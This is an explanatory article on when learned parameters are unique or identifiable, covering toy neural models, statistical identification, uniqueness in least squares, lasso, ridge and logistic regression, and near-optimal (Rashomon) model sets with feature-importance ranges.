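# Uniqueness and identifiability of learned parameters in convex and non-convex training

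## What does it mean for learned parameters to be unique?

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for values that make the formula fit a set of examples. In a neural network, most of the parameters are weights, numbers that multiply one quantity before it is used to compute the next. In the simplest sense, learned parameters are unique if no other values would fit the examples equally well. The slope and intercept of a least-squares line through scattered points are normally unique, whereas many settings of a neural network's weights normally fit equally well and often compute exactly the same function. Statisticians and economists have studied the general problem, which they call identification, since at least the 1940s. It now also matters to researchers who try to explain trained networks by examining their weights.

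### Models, losses and training runs

Let θ denote the full list of parameters and f_θ the function that the model computes with them, so an input x produces the output f_θ(x). The model thus defines a map from parameter settings to functions, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls the realization map. The paper calls the set of all settings that produce a function f the fiber of f. A fiber may contain one setting, several, or a continuum.

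Training needs a score. For n examples, each an input x_i with a desired output y_i, the squared loss is

L(θ) = ½ Σ (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)²,

and other tasks use other losses. A minimiser is a setting at which L is as low as it can be anywhere. Gradient descent, the standard way of looking for one, starts at some setting and steps downhill again and again:

θ_(k+1) = θ_k − η∇L(θ_k).

Here the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small positive step size. In practice, each step uses only a random batch of the examples. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed start at different points and may end at different points.

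A network with one hidden layer computes

f_θ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + c₁) + … + a_hσ(w_h·x + c_h).

Each of the h terms is a neuron. Neuron j multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights w_j, adds up the products and a constant c_j (its bias), applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight a_j. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the w_j are the rows of a matrix W₁, and the c_j and a_j are collected in c and W₂, the formula shortens to f_θ(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + c). Deeper networks repeat this pattern over more layers.

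### One line, fitted twice

If we fit the model y = wx to the single example x = 1, y = 2, the loss is ½(w − 2)², a parabola with its only minimum at w = 2. Adding more examples from the line y = 2x would multiply this loss by a constant, so the minimiser would stay at w = 2.

We can also fit y = abx to the same example. This is a network with one neuron, no bias and no σ, where b is the incoming weight and a the outgoing one. It can represent exactly the same functions as before, since any w can be written as ab with a = w and b = 1. But the loss is now ½(ab − 2)², which is zero wherever ab = 2, for example at (a, b) = (1, 2), (4, ½) and (−1, −2). These minimisers form both branches of a hyperbola. The loss is also no longer convex. Between any two settings, a convex loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. But at (1.5, 1.5), halfway between the minimisers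 (1, 2) and (2, 1), the product is 2.25 and the loss is 1/32, which is above the zero loss at either end.

Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, analyze this model with a target of 1 instead of the 2 used here. The origin is a saddle point because the gradient is zero there, but the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss is at its minimum.

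Their calculation also shows which minimiser a run will reach. With the error e = 2 − ab, one step of gradient descent adds ηeb to a and ηea to b. In the limit of very small steps, a² − b² therefore stays constant. (With steps of finite size it shrinks by the factor 1 − η²e² at each step, a slight correction when η is small.) The data determine only the product ab = 2, so the individual values of a and b depend on where the run starts. A run that starts at a = 1, b = 0 ends near a = 1.60, b = 1.25, while one that starts at a = 3, b = 0 ends near a = 3.07, b = 0.65.

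The same holds when the input is a vector. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) study the version f(x) = a(w·x), in which x and the incoming weights w are vectors. Even when the data determine a unique best coefficient vector aw, the best parameter settings form a hyperbola, with one branch for positive a and another for negative a.

### Four questions

People who ask whether a trained model is unique may have any of four things in mind:

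- Does only one parameter setting reach the lowest loss?
- Do all minimisers give the same function?
- Does a function fix the parameters that produce it? This is identifiability.
- Does a trained model, with its weights known, have only one valid explanation?

The last of these depends on a standard for what counts as an explanation. The other three are purely mathematical, and four toy fits are enough to distinguish them.

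| Model and training example | One minimiser? | One best function? | Does each function fix its parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = wx, example x = 1, y = 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| y = abx, example x = 1, y = 2 | no | yes | no |
| y = wx, example x = 0, y = 0 | no | no | yes |
| y = w²x, example x = 1, y = 0 | yes | yes | no |

Every slope w fits an example at x = 0 perfectly, but each w gives a different line, so the line determines w. For the model y = w²x with loss ½w⁴, only w = 0 minimises the loss. However, w = 3 and w = −3 give the same line, so the line does not always determine w.

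If the loss has only one minimiser, there is only one best function. If all minimisers give the same function, and only one parameter setting produces that function, then there is only one minimiser. Apart from these two implications, these properties can vary independently. A loss is strictly convex if, between any two different settings, it lies strictly below the straight line joining its values at those settings. Such a loss has at most one minimiser. A network with a hidden layer usually has many, if only because reordering its hidden neurons changes the weights but not the function.

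### Identifiability as statisticians define it

In statistics, a model assigns each parameter setting a probability distribution over the possible data. The notes *Rothenberg (1971)* restate the definitions from the standard reference, *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971). Two settings are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the data. A setting is identifiable if no other setting is observationally equivalent to it, and locally identifiable if no other setting within some small neighbourhood is. To apply these definitions to the slope model, suppose y = f_θ(x) plus random noise of a known kind. Two settings are then observationally equivalent exactly when their functions agree on every input that can occur.

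Rothenberg proved that, under weak regularity conditions, local identifiability is equivalent to the nonsingularity of the information matrix. This matrix measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in each parameter, and it is singular if changing the parameters in some direction has no first-order effect on that probability. For y = wx with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the matrix is a single number, the average of x², which is positive unless every input is zero. For y = abx, it is the average of x² times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). The determinant is proportional to a²b² − (ab)², which is 0 for all a and b, so this model fails the test everywhere. The direction with no first-order effect is (a, −b). For example, raising a by one per cent and lowering b by one per cent hardly changes the product.

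The notes state the theorem for points around which the information matrix has constant rank. The model y = w²x shows why this regularity condition matters. At w = 0 the information is zero, yet w = 0 is identifiable because no other w gives a flat line. The theorem does not cover this point because the information is positive at every other w, so the rank is not constant around w = 0.

Some functions of a model's parameters can be identifiable even when the parameters themselves are not. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* entry *identification*, call a function of the parameters identifiable if all equivalent settings give it the same value. In y = abx, the product ab is identifiable, but the size of a is not. When the product is 2, we can also identify that neither weight is zero and that both have the same sign.

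All of these definitions concern what unlimited data would determine about the parameters. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split statistical inference into two steps: inferring the distribution from the observations, then inferring the parameters of the equations from that distribution. Small samples and noise cause errors in the first step. If someone measures y once at x = 1 and gets 2.1, the estimate of w is off by 0.1, and repeated measurements will tend to shrink the error. With y = abx, the same measurements give an increasingly accurate estimate of the product ab but never determine a and b separately. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, therefore places identification before estimation and asks what one would know about a parameter given the whole population that the data come from.

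Researchers who fit differential equations in biology have separate names for the two problems. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) distinguishes structural identifiability, which assumes ideal, noise-free measurements, from practical identifiability, which concerns finite, noisy ones. More data of the same kind cannot fix a structural failure, but a new kind of measurement sometimes can. For example, recording the intermediate value bx along with the output would determine b from one example with a nonzero x.

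People confuse unique minimisers with identifiable parameters partly because of the vocabulary. Lewbel describes a usage, "extremum based identification", in which a parameter counts as identified if the optimum of some objective, computed over the whole population, determines it. He shows how this can mislead, using the example of a random variable W with mean θ₀. The distribution of W determines θ₀, including its sign. But if θ₀ is positive, the average of (W − |ζ|)² is minimised at both ζ = θ₀ and ζ = −θ₀, because this objective depends only on the absolute value of ζ.

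Theorists studying neural networks usually assume the function is known and ask how much of θ it determines. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, note that such results require knowing the function on its entire domain. Agreement on a finite training sample is a weaker condition, so it can only enlarge the set of networks that qualify. They also define "identifiable up to" formally. A class of networks is identifiable up to an equivalence relation if any two networks in the class that compute the same function are equivalent under that relation. The relation is useful only if it is stated explicitly in terms of the weights, because every class is trivially identifiable up to "computes the same function". For y = abx, the natural relation is rescaling, which turns (a, b) into (ta, b/t) for any nonzero t. Rescaling connects all the settings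 that give the same sloping line, but not all those that give the flat line. For example, (0, 5) and (5, 0) both give y = 0, but no rescaling turns one into the other.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that almost every ReLU architecture has a region of parameter settings where the network's function determines the parameters up to reordering and rescaling of neurons. They also prove that this fails in other regions, even where no neuron is superfluous. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, consider data generated by a ReLU network that meets a certain condition. They show that any network of the same architecture that makes no error over the whole input distribution must have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

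### From weights to explanations

Even when every weight of a trained model is known, there may be more than one valid explanation of what it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics and define identifiability of explanation as the property that only one explanation meets a fixed standard of validity. Suppose the model y = abx is trained to a = 1, b = 2. If an explanation only has to predict the output, "it doubles the input" and "it halves the input and then quadruples it" are both valid. If it must also match the intermediate value bx = 2x, the second is ruled out. The stricter standard removes the ambiguity in this small model, but it may not in others. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations of small trained networks even under strict causal standards.

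An analyst who interprets a model's weights may mistake an accident of the starting point for something the data required. Suppose one run ends at a = 1, b = 2, and the analyst reports that the first layer doubles its input. Another run ends at a = 4, b = ½, where the first layer halves it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two models agree on every input, and the data favoured neither set of weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues note that interpreting what a layer represents is more meaningful if the function determines the weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and traces a range of failures in interpretability research to a common cause, non-identifiability. But in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001) treat uniqueness, correspondence to reality and interpretability as three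 separate aspects of identification, and they warn that an analyst can still misinterpret a correctly identified model.

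## When does convex training have exactly one solution?

A convex loss can have one minimiser, infinitely many, or none, although people often say that a convex problem, unlike a neural network, has a unique optimum. Even a strictly convex function may have no minimiser, so the textbook exercise statement quoted in Chhin (2019), *Convexity and Uniqueness*, that "Strictly convex functions always have exactly one minimizer" is also false. Ordinary statistical models such as least squares and logistic regression provide examples of all three cases.

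### What convexity guarantees

As a formula, convexity of a loss L means that, for any two settings θ and θ′ and any t between 0 and 1,

L(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) ≤ tL(θ) + (1 − t)L(θ′).

Under strict convexity, the inequality is strict whenever θ ≠ θ′ and 0 < t < 1.

Every local minimum of a convex loss is global. Suppose θ is a local minimum but some θ′ has a lower loss. By convexity, the loss at any point between θ and θ′ is at most a weighted average of L(θ) and L(θ′), which is less than L(θ). Some of these points are arbitrarily close to θ, so θ cannot be a local minimum. *Why convexity?* (Davenport, 2021) gives a version of this proof and also shows that the gradient of a differentiable convex loss is zero only at minimisers. Convex problems therefore have no saddle points like the one at the origin for the model y = abx.

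El Ghaoui points out in *local and global optima in convex optimization* that the minimisers also form a convex set. If θ and θ′ both reach the lowest value m, the right side of the inequality equals m, so every point between them also has a loss of m. A convex loss therefore cannot have exactly two minimisers, or two separate branches of them like the hyperbola of y = abx.

A strictly convex loss has at most one minimiser. If it had two, the loss at the point halfway between them would be below the minimum, which is impossible. A loss can also have a single minimiser without being strictly convex. For example, |w| is not strictly convex, because it is straight on either side of zero, but its only minimiser is w = 0.

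None of this shows that a minimiser exists. The function e^(−w) is strictly convex, but it keeps falling as w grows and never reaches its lower limit of zero. A stronger property rules this out. A loss is strongly convex if, for some μ > 0, it remains convex after we subtract (μ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector θ. A differentiable convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. Applying that fact to what is left after the subtraction gives, for any θ₀,

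L(θ) ≥ L(θ₀) + ∇L(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

If θ is further than 2‖∇L(θ₀)‖/μ from θ₀, the squared term outweighs the gradient term and the loss exceeds L(θ₀). Any minimiser must therefore lie in the closed ball of that radius around θ₀, and a continuous function always reaches its minimum on a closed ball. Strong convexity implies strict convexity, so there is exactly one minimiser.

If θ₀ is the minimiser, the gradient term vanishes, so any setting whose loss is within ε of the minimum lies within √(2ε/μ) of θ₀. When μ is tiny, very different settings can be nearly as good as the minimiser. Strong convexity is sufficient for a unique minimiser but not necessary. The loss ½w⁴, from the earlier model y = w²x, has a single minimiser even though its curvature is zero there.

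### Least squares and the duplicated predictor

Suppose we have n examples and p predictors, the input variables of a linear model. Let X be the data matrix with one row per example and one column per predictor, and let y now be the list of the n desired outputs. Least squares minimises

L(w) = ½‖y − Xw‖².

A minimiser always exists, because the possible predictions Xw fill a line, plane or higher-dimensional subspace, and some point of that subspace is closest to y. To see whether it is unique, take a minimiser w and add any vector v to it:

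L(w + v) = L(w) − (y − Xw)·Xv + ½‖Xv‖².

The middle term is zero because the gradient is zero at w, so w + v is also a minimiser exactly when Xv = 0. A nonzero v with Xv = 0 exists exactly when the columns of X are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The least-squares solution is therefore unique if and only if the columns are linearly independent. This condition does not depend on the outputs y, and it always fails when there are more predictors than examples.

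For least squares, the minimiser is unique exactly when the loss is strongly convex. The loss has Hessian XᵀX, whose smallest eigenvalue is the largest possible strong convexity constant μ. This eigenvalue is positive exactly when the columns of X are linearly independent. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, XᵀX is also the Fisher information matrix of the sample, so this condition agrees with Rothenberg's test for identifiability.

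The simplest case where uniqueness fails is a duplicated column. Suppose both predictors equal 1 in the only example and the desired output is 2. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², so only the sum of the weights matters. The settings (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99) all fit perfectly, as does every other point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Depending on which solution training finds, an analyst might conclude that the second predictor increases the output, has no effect, or strongly reduces it. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, notes that whenever the columns are linearly dependent, some predictor has a positive coefficient in one least-squares solution and a negative one in another.

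Gradient descent still returns a single answer, but even with a convex loss, that answer can depend on where the run starts. The two weights always have the same gradient, so each step changes them equally and w₁ − w₂ stays constant. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while a run from (100, −100) ends at (101, −99). More generally, gradient descent from the origin converges to the least-squares solution with the smallest norm ‖w‖, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) recall in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

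### Why the fitted values agree anyway

All the settings on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 make the same prediction for the training example. More generally, all minimisers of a loss f(Xw) + P(w) give the same fitted values Xw if f is strictly convex in the predictions and P is a convex penalty on the weights, possibly zero. Suppose two minimisers gave different fitted values. At their midpoint, f would be strictly below the average of its values at the two minimisers, and P would be no higher than the average of its own, so the total loss would be below the minimum, which is impossible. Since all minimisers have the same total loss and the same value of f, they also have the same value of P.

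A loss can be strictly convex in the predictions without being strictly convex in the weights. For example, the squared error ½(u − 2)² is minimised by only one prediction, u = 2, but infinitely many pairs of weights produce it. If the loss is convex but not strictly convex in the predictions, the predictions may not be unique either. Suppose a model predicts wx, and two examples have the same input x = 1 but desired outputs of 1 and 3. The total absolute error |w − 1| + |w − 3| has its minimum value of 2 at every w from 1 to 3, so every prediction in that range is optimal.

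Settings that agree on the training inputs can give different predictions on other inputs. For the new input (1, 0), the settings (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99) predict 1, 2 and 101. In least squares, all minimisers agree on a new input exactly when that input is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The input (3, 3) is such a sum, so all three settings predict 6.

Some convex models have weights that no amount of data can determine. In multi-class logistic regression, each class has its own weight vector w_k, and the model turns the scores w_k·x into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same vector to every w_k shifts all the scores for an input equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Removing this parameter symmetry requires a penalty or a further convention.

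### What penalties do

A common remedy for dependent columns is to add a penalty on the size of the weights. Ridge regression adds (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. This makes any convex loss strongly convex, with μ at least λ, so there is exactly one minimiser for every data set. For the duplicated predictor we minimise

½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

Swapping the two weights does not change this expression, so swapping the minimiser's weights also gives a minimiser. The minimiser is unique, so its two weights must be equal, and setting the derivative to zero gives w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + λ). With λ = 0.5, both weights are 0.8. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches (1, 1), the smallest-norm solution, which gradient descent finds from the origin. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, state that identical predictors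 get equal weights under any strictly convex penalty, but the result also requires that swapping the two weights leaves the penalty unchanged, as it does here.

The equal split therefore comes from the penalty. The data contain no evidence that the two columns contribute equally, and the penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + 4w₂²), which is also strictly convex, would make the first weight four times the second.

The lasso instead adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights. It is popular because it sets many weights to exactly zero, which appears to select the predictors that matter. For a given non-negative total s = w₁ + w₂, the sum |w₁| + |w₂| is at least s, and it equals s exactly when neither weight is negative. The problem therefore reduces to minimising ½(s − 2)² + λs, which gives s = 2 − λ if λ is below 2. With λ = 0.5 the total is 1.5, and all non-negative splits of it are equally good, including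 (1.5, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1.5). The penalty rules out (101, −99) but does not determine which of the two columns to use.

Adding a small squared penalty to the lasso, a combination Zou and Hastie call the elastic net, makes the solution unique again. With λ = 0.5 for both the absolute and squared penalties, the only minimiser in the example is (0.6, 0.6). For squared loss, the University of Pennsylvania's *elastic net* notes show that the solution stays unique even if the model includes an unpenalised intercept. Changing the intercept alone shifts every prediction by the same amount, so the squared error supplies the curvature that the penalty lacks in that direction.

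### When the lasso has one solution

The lasso can have several solutions even if no two predictors are identical. Tibshirani gave an example with five observations and ten predictors, in which the fourth predictor is the average of the second and third. With λ = 1, two algorithms returned different solutions. The first four weights were (−0.893, 0.620, 0.375, 0.497) in one and (−0.893, 0.869, 0.624, 0) in the other, and the remaining six were zero in both, so whether the fourth predictor seems to matter depends on the algorithm. Setting the fourth weight to zero and adding half of its value to each of the second and third turns the first solution into the second without changing the predictions or the total absolute weight.

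Even when the lasso has several solutions, Tibshirani proves that no two of them give the same predictor weights of opposite sign. He also shows how to compute the range of each weight over all solutions. In his example, the second weight ranges from 0.246 to 0.869, so every solution uses the second predictor. Either the third or the fourth weight can be zero, but not both.

Tibshirani also gives a sufficient condition for a single solution, which is that the columns of the data matrix are in general position. Each column is a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are the predictor's values in the n examples. We mark each point and its mirror image through the origin. A flat is a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent, and it need not pass through the origin. The columns are in general position if, for every k below n, no k-dimensional flat contains more than k + 1 marked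 points, counting a point and its mirror image as one. When n is at least 3, this means that no two points coincide, no three lie on a line and no four lie in a plane. Duplicated columns violate the condition because their points coincide. Tibshirani's fourth column violates it because it lies midway between the second and third, which puts three points on a line.

To see why this condition suffices, suppose two lasso solutions differ by a nonzero vector v, and let s_i be the sign of weight i in whichever solution uses it. Both solutions give the same predictions, so the sum of v_i X_i is zero, where X_i is the i-th column. Both have the same total absolute weight, so the sum of s_i v_i is zero. The first sum equals the sum of (s_i v_i)(s_i X_i), which is a combination of marked points whose coefficients add up to zero. We can therefore write one of these points as a combination of the others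 with coefficients that add up to one, so it lies on the flat through them. At a lasso optimum, each of these points also has the same inner product, λ, with the residual y − Xw, so they all lie on one flat of dimension n − 1. Some flat of dimension k < n must therefore contain more than k + 1 marked points, which general position forbids.

If the entries of X come from a continuous probability distribution, the columns are in general position with probability one, however many predictors there are. Chrétien and Darses (2011), in *On the Uniform Generic Uniqueness of the LASSO Estimator*, derive almost-sure uniqueness from a different condition on the data matrix. Tibshirani extends his result from squared error to any differentiable loss that is strictly convex in the predictions, including the logistic loss. In practice, uniqueness can fail when X contains yes/no variables, counts or columns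 computed from other columns.

General position is sufficient but not necessary for a unique lasso solution. Schneider and Ewald (2017), in *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator*, give an example with the columns (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3). The first two are identical, yet the lasso solution is unique for every y. Both copies always get zero weight, because a weight of 1 on either has the same effect as weights of ½ on the third column and −1/6 on the fourth, whose absolute values sum to only 2/3.

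Schneider and Ewald also find the exact condition. It uses a box in p dimensions, centred on the origin, that extends λ_j in each direction along axis j, where λ_j is the penalty on weight j. The lasso has one solution for every y exactly when the subspace spanned by the rows of X does not intersect any face of the box whose dimension is below p minus the rank of X. With one example and two predictors, the box is a rectangle and the subspace is a line, which must not pass through the corners. For the duplicated predictor, the row is (1, 1) and the box is a square, so the line passes through two corners. If the row is (1, 2) and the penalties are equal, the line crosses the sides between the corners and the solution is unique. But if the penalties are 1 and 2, the line passes through two corners again. For y = 3, the settings (2, 0), (1, ½) and (0, 1) are then all optimal, although the columns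 are in general position. Tibshirani's guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that every weight has the same penalty.

### Logistic regression without a minimiser

Logistic regression predicts one of two classes, which we label y_i = 1 and y_i = −1. It minimises

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i)).

This loss is convex, and it is strictly convex if the columns of X are linearly independent. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly, so that y_i w·x_i > 0 for all i. Multiplying such a w by ever larger numbers brings the loss as close to zero as we like. But each term is positive at any finite w, so the loss never reaches zero and has no minimiser.

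For example, if x = 1 belongs to class 1 and x = −1 to class −1, the loss is 2 log(1 + e^(−w)). It falls from about 0.63 at w = 1 to 0.013 at w = 5 and 0.00009 at w = 10. If we add a contradictory example with x = 1 and class −1, the data are no longer separable, and the loss has exactly one minimiser, at w = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

Separable data are common in high dimensions. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that, in the setting it studies, the training data are separable with high probability when there are far more features than examples. If the rows of X are linearly independent, Xw = y has an exact solution, and any solution w classifies every example correctly.

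Gradient descent on separable data increases the norm of w without limit, but the direction of w settles down. Soudry and colleagues identify the limit as the maximum-margin direction. The margin of w is the smallest value of y_i w·x_i/‖w‖, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example when w classifies everything correctly. To find the direction with the largest margin, we can minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every example. This objective is strongly convex and the permitted settings form a closed convex set, so there is exactly one solution ŵ. After t steps, gradient descent is at

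w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. In least squares with dependent columns, by contrast, the effect of the starting point never fades.

The margin matters because the loss decays exponentially. When y_i w·x_i is large, example i contributes about exp(−y_i w·x_i) to the loss. An example with y_i w·x_i = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as an example of the same norm with y_i w·x_i = 20. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient, and all further growth in w is a combination of those examples. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with data whose nearest examples are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one class and their mirror images in the other. The direction (1, 0) classifies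 these four points correctly with a margin of 0.5, but gradient descent tends towards (1, 1), where the margin is √2.

The direction of the weights converges very slowly. For almost all data sets, its error after t steps shrinks only like 1/log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t. Halving the error in direction means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The size of the weights mainly reflects the length of training. Soudry and colleagues saw the weights grow similarly in a convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 images, a non-convex problem outside their main theorem. The norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5 between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

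The limiting direction also depends on the loss, the optimiser and how we treat the intercept. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves convergence to the maximum margin for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and shows that this convergence fails for heavier tails. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the optimiser Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs. If we treat the intercept as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent maximises the margin in the enlarged space, which can give a different boundary from the standard maximum-margin classifier.

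*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the maximum margin to the minimum norm in least squares, since each singles out one of infinitely many predictors with no training error. A penalty can make either choice explicit. Adding (λ/2)w² to the loss 2 log(1 + e^(−w)) gives exactly one minimiser, at about 2.13 for λ = 0.1 and 5.83 for λ = 0.001. With more than one weight, the direction of the penalised solution tends to the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero, a result that Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset and colleagues. An absolute-value penalty also guarantees that a minimiser exists, but its limit maximises a different margin, in which the size of w is the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

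## Does a unique solution settle what the weights mean?

When a convex loss has one minimiser, everyone who fits the model to the same data gets the same weights, but may still misinterpret them. Very different weights may predict almost as well. A predictor may have a large weight even though it is unrelated to the outcome. A penalty or convention may also have determined which of many equivalent settings became the solution. All three problems occur in linear models, where we can calculate their effects exactly.

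### Nearly tied weights

Take two predictors with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Suppose the weights (0.5, 0.5) minimise the mean squared error of the prediction w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The predictors are linearly independent, so no other weights do as well. If we change the weights by δ₁ and δ₂, the mean squared error rises by the average of (δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂)², which is

δ₁² + δ₂² + 2(0.99)δ₁δ₂.

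Raising both weights by d increases the mean squared error by 3.98d². Raising the first by d and lowering the second by d increases it by only 0.02d², because x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in most examples. Setting 0.02d² = 0.01 gives d ≈ 0.71, so the weights (1.21, −0.21) and (−0.21, 1.21) each add only about 0.01 to the mean squared error. An analyst would conclude that either x₁ or x₂ lowers the outcome, depending on which pair of weights they saw.

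If the noise in the outcome has variance 1, this margin is one per cent of the lowest possible error. With 100 examples, each weight has a standard error of about 0.71, so a new sample could easily reverse a weight's sign. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the same margin would keep both weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

The near-optimal set contains all models of a class whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. Researchers often call it the Rashomon set, after Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many good explanations of the same data. For linear models with squared error, it is the ellipsoid

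(w − w*)ᵀA(w − w*) ≤ ε,

where w* is the best setting, A is XᵀX/n and ε is the margin in mean squared error. For our two predictors it is an ellipse about 14 times as long as it is wide. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give a formula for the range of any weighted sum a·w over the ellipsoid:

a·w* ± √(ε aᵀA⁻¹a).

With ε = 0.01, w₁ ranges from −0.21 to 1.21, but w₁ + w₂ only ranges from 0.90 to 1.10. The data determine the combined effect of the two predictors well but only weakly constrain how it is divided between them.

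### Importance across all good models

The same problem affects measures of how important a predictor is. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, measure a model's reliance on a predictor by how much the loss grows when random draws replace that predictor's values. In a linear model with squared error, the growth is twice the covariance between w_jx_j and what remains of y after we subtract the other predictors' contributions. For the correlated pair, this gives:

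| Weights | Extra error | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.005 | 1.99 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.005 | 0 | 1.99 |
| (1.21, −0.21) | 0.01 | 2.90 | 0.08 |

Dong and Rudin plot how much each near-optimal model relies on each predictor and call the result a variable importance cloud. If the cloud slopes downwards for a pair of predictors, a good model can rely less on one by relying more on the other.

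They tried this with logistic regression on survey data about whether drivers would accept a coffee shop coupon. They measured reliance as a ratio of losses, so a value of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable. Across the near-optimal models, reliance ranged from 1.19 to 1.31 for whether the person never drinks coffee, from 1.06 to 1.16 for whether they had no urgent destination, and from 1.00 to 1.06 for whether the coupon expired within a day. Every near-optimal model therefore relied on the first two variables, but at least one made essentially no use of the third.

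In data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Dong and Rudin found good models of reoffending that did not rely on race. Race tended to be important only in models that relied less on prior criminal history. They present this as a reply to the news organisation ProPublica, which had inferred racial bias in COMPAS, a commercial risk score, from one linear model of that score. However, Dong and Rudin's models predict reoffending rather than the score, so they do not show whether the score depends on race.

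*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* lists summaries besides the cloud, including a range or a distribution of importance. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) counts how many of the near-optimal sparse logistic models use each feature. This count can mislead when features are interchangeable. If half the good models use one feature and the other half use its near-copy, each scores only ½, although every good model needs one of them. In one of the paper's experiments, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 with a similar importance score, which suggests the two are nearly interchangeable.

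Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, compute ranges of feature importance for models that add up a step function of each feature instead of a weighted value of each feature. When the step positions are fixed, the loss is convex but not quadratic, so the near-optimal set is not exactly an ellipsoid. They search for the largest ellipsoid that fits almost entirely inside the set, then find each feature's lowest and highest importance within that ellipsoid. In a diabetes dataset, with a margin of one per cent, blood glucose was important even in the model that relied on it least.

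The shape of a curve can be much less certain. In intensive-care data, one fitted curve dipped suddenly where the PF ratio, a measure of lung function, was about 330. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 models from their ellipsoid, and the curve jumped down at that point in 7,012 of them and up in some of the others. Only about 0.012 per cent of the data fell in that step, so its height had little effect on the loss.

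Laberge and colleagues report only statements that are true of every near-optimal model. They call a feature's contribution to a prediction positive only if its minimum across these models is above zero, and they rank one feature above another only if every model does. Some pairs of features therefore remain unranked. In an additive model of house prices, the prediction for the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, ranged from $40,000 to $83,000 across the near-optimal models. Having no garage appeared to lower this prediction, but the sign of its contribution varied between models, so they left it out of the ranking. They had already removed features that correlated strongly with others, because they expected such features to cause more disagreement.

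All such results depend on the margin. For the correlated pair, both weights are positive in every near-optimal model if ε is below about 0.005, but w₁ ranges from −0.92 to 1.92 if ε is 0.04. Laberge and colleagues plot how many statements still hold as the margin grows, and choose a margin near a bend in the curve so that their statements would also hold at a slightly larger one. The results also depend on the model class and the loss. *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which extends importance clouds to several model classes at once, describes a set of supposedly near-optimal decision trees, some of which had a larger squared error in their predicted probabilities than a constant prediction. Some features therefore had negative importance.

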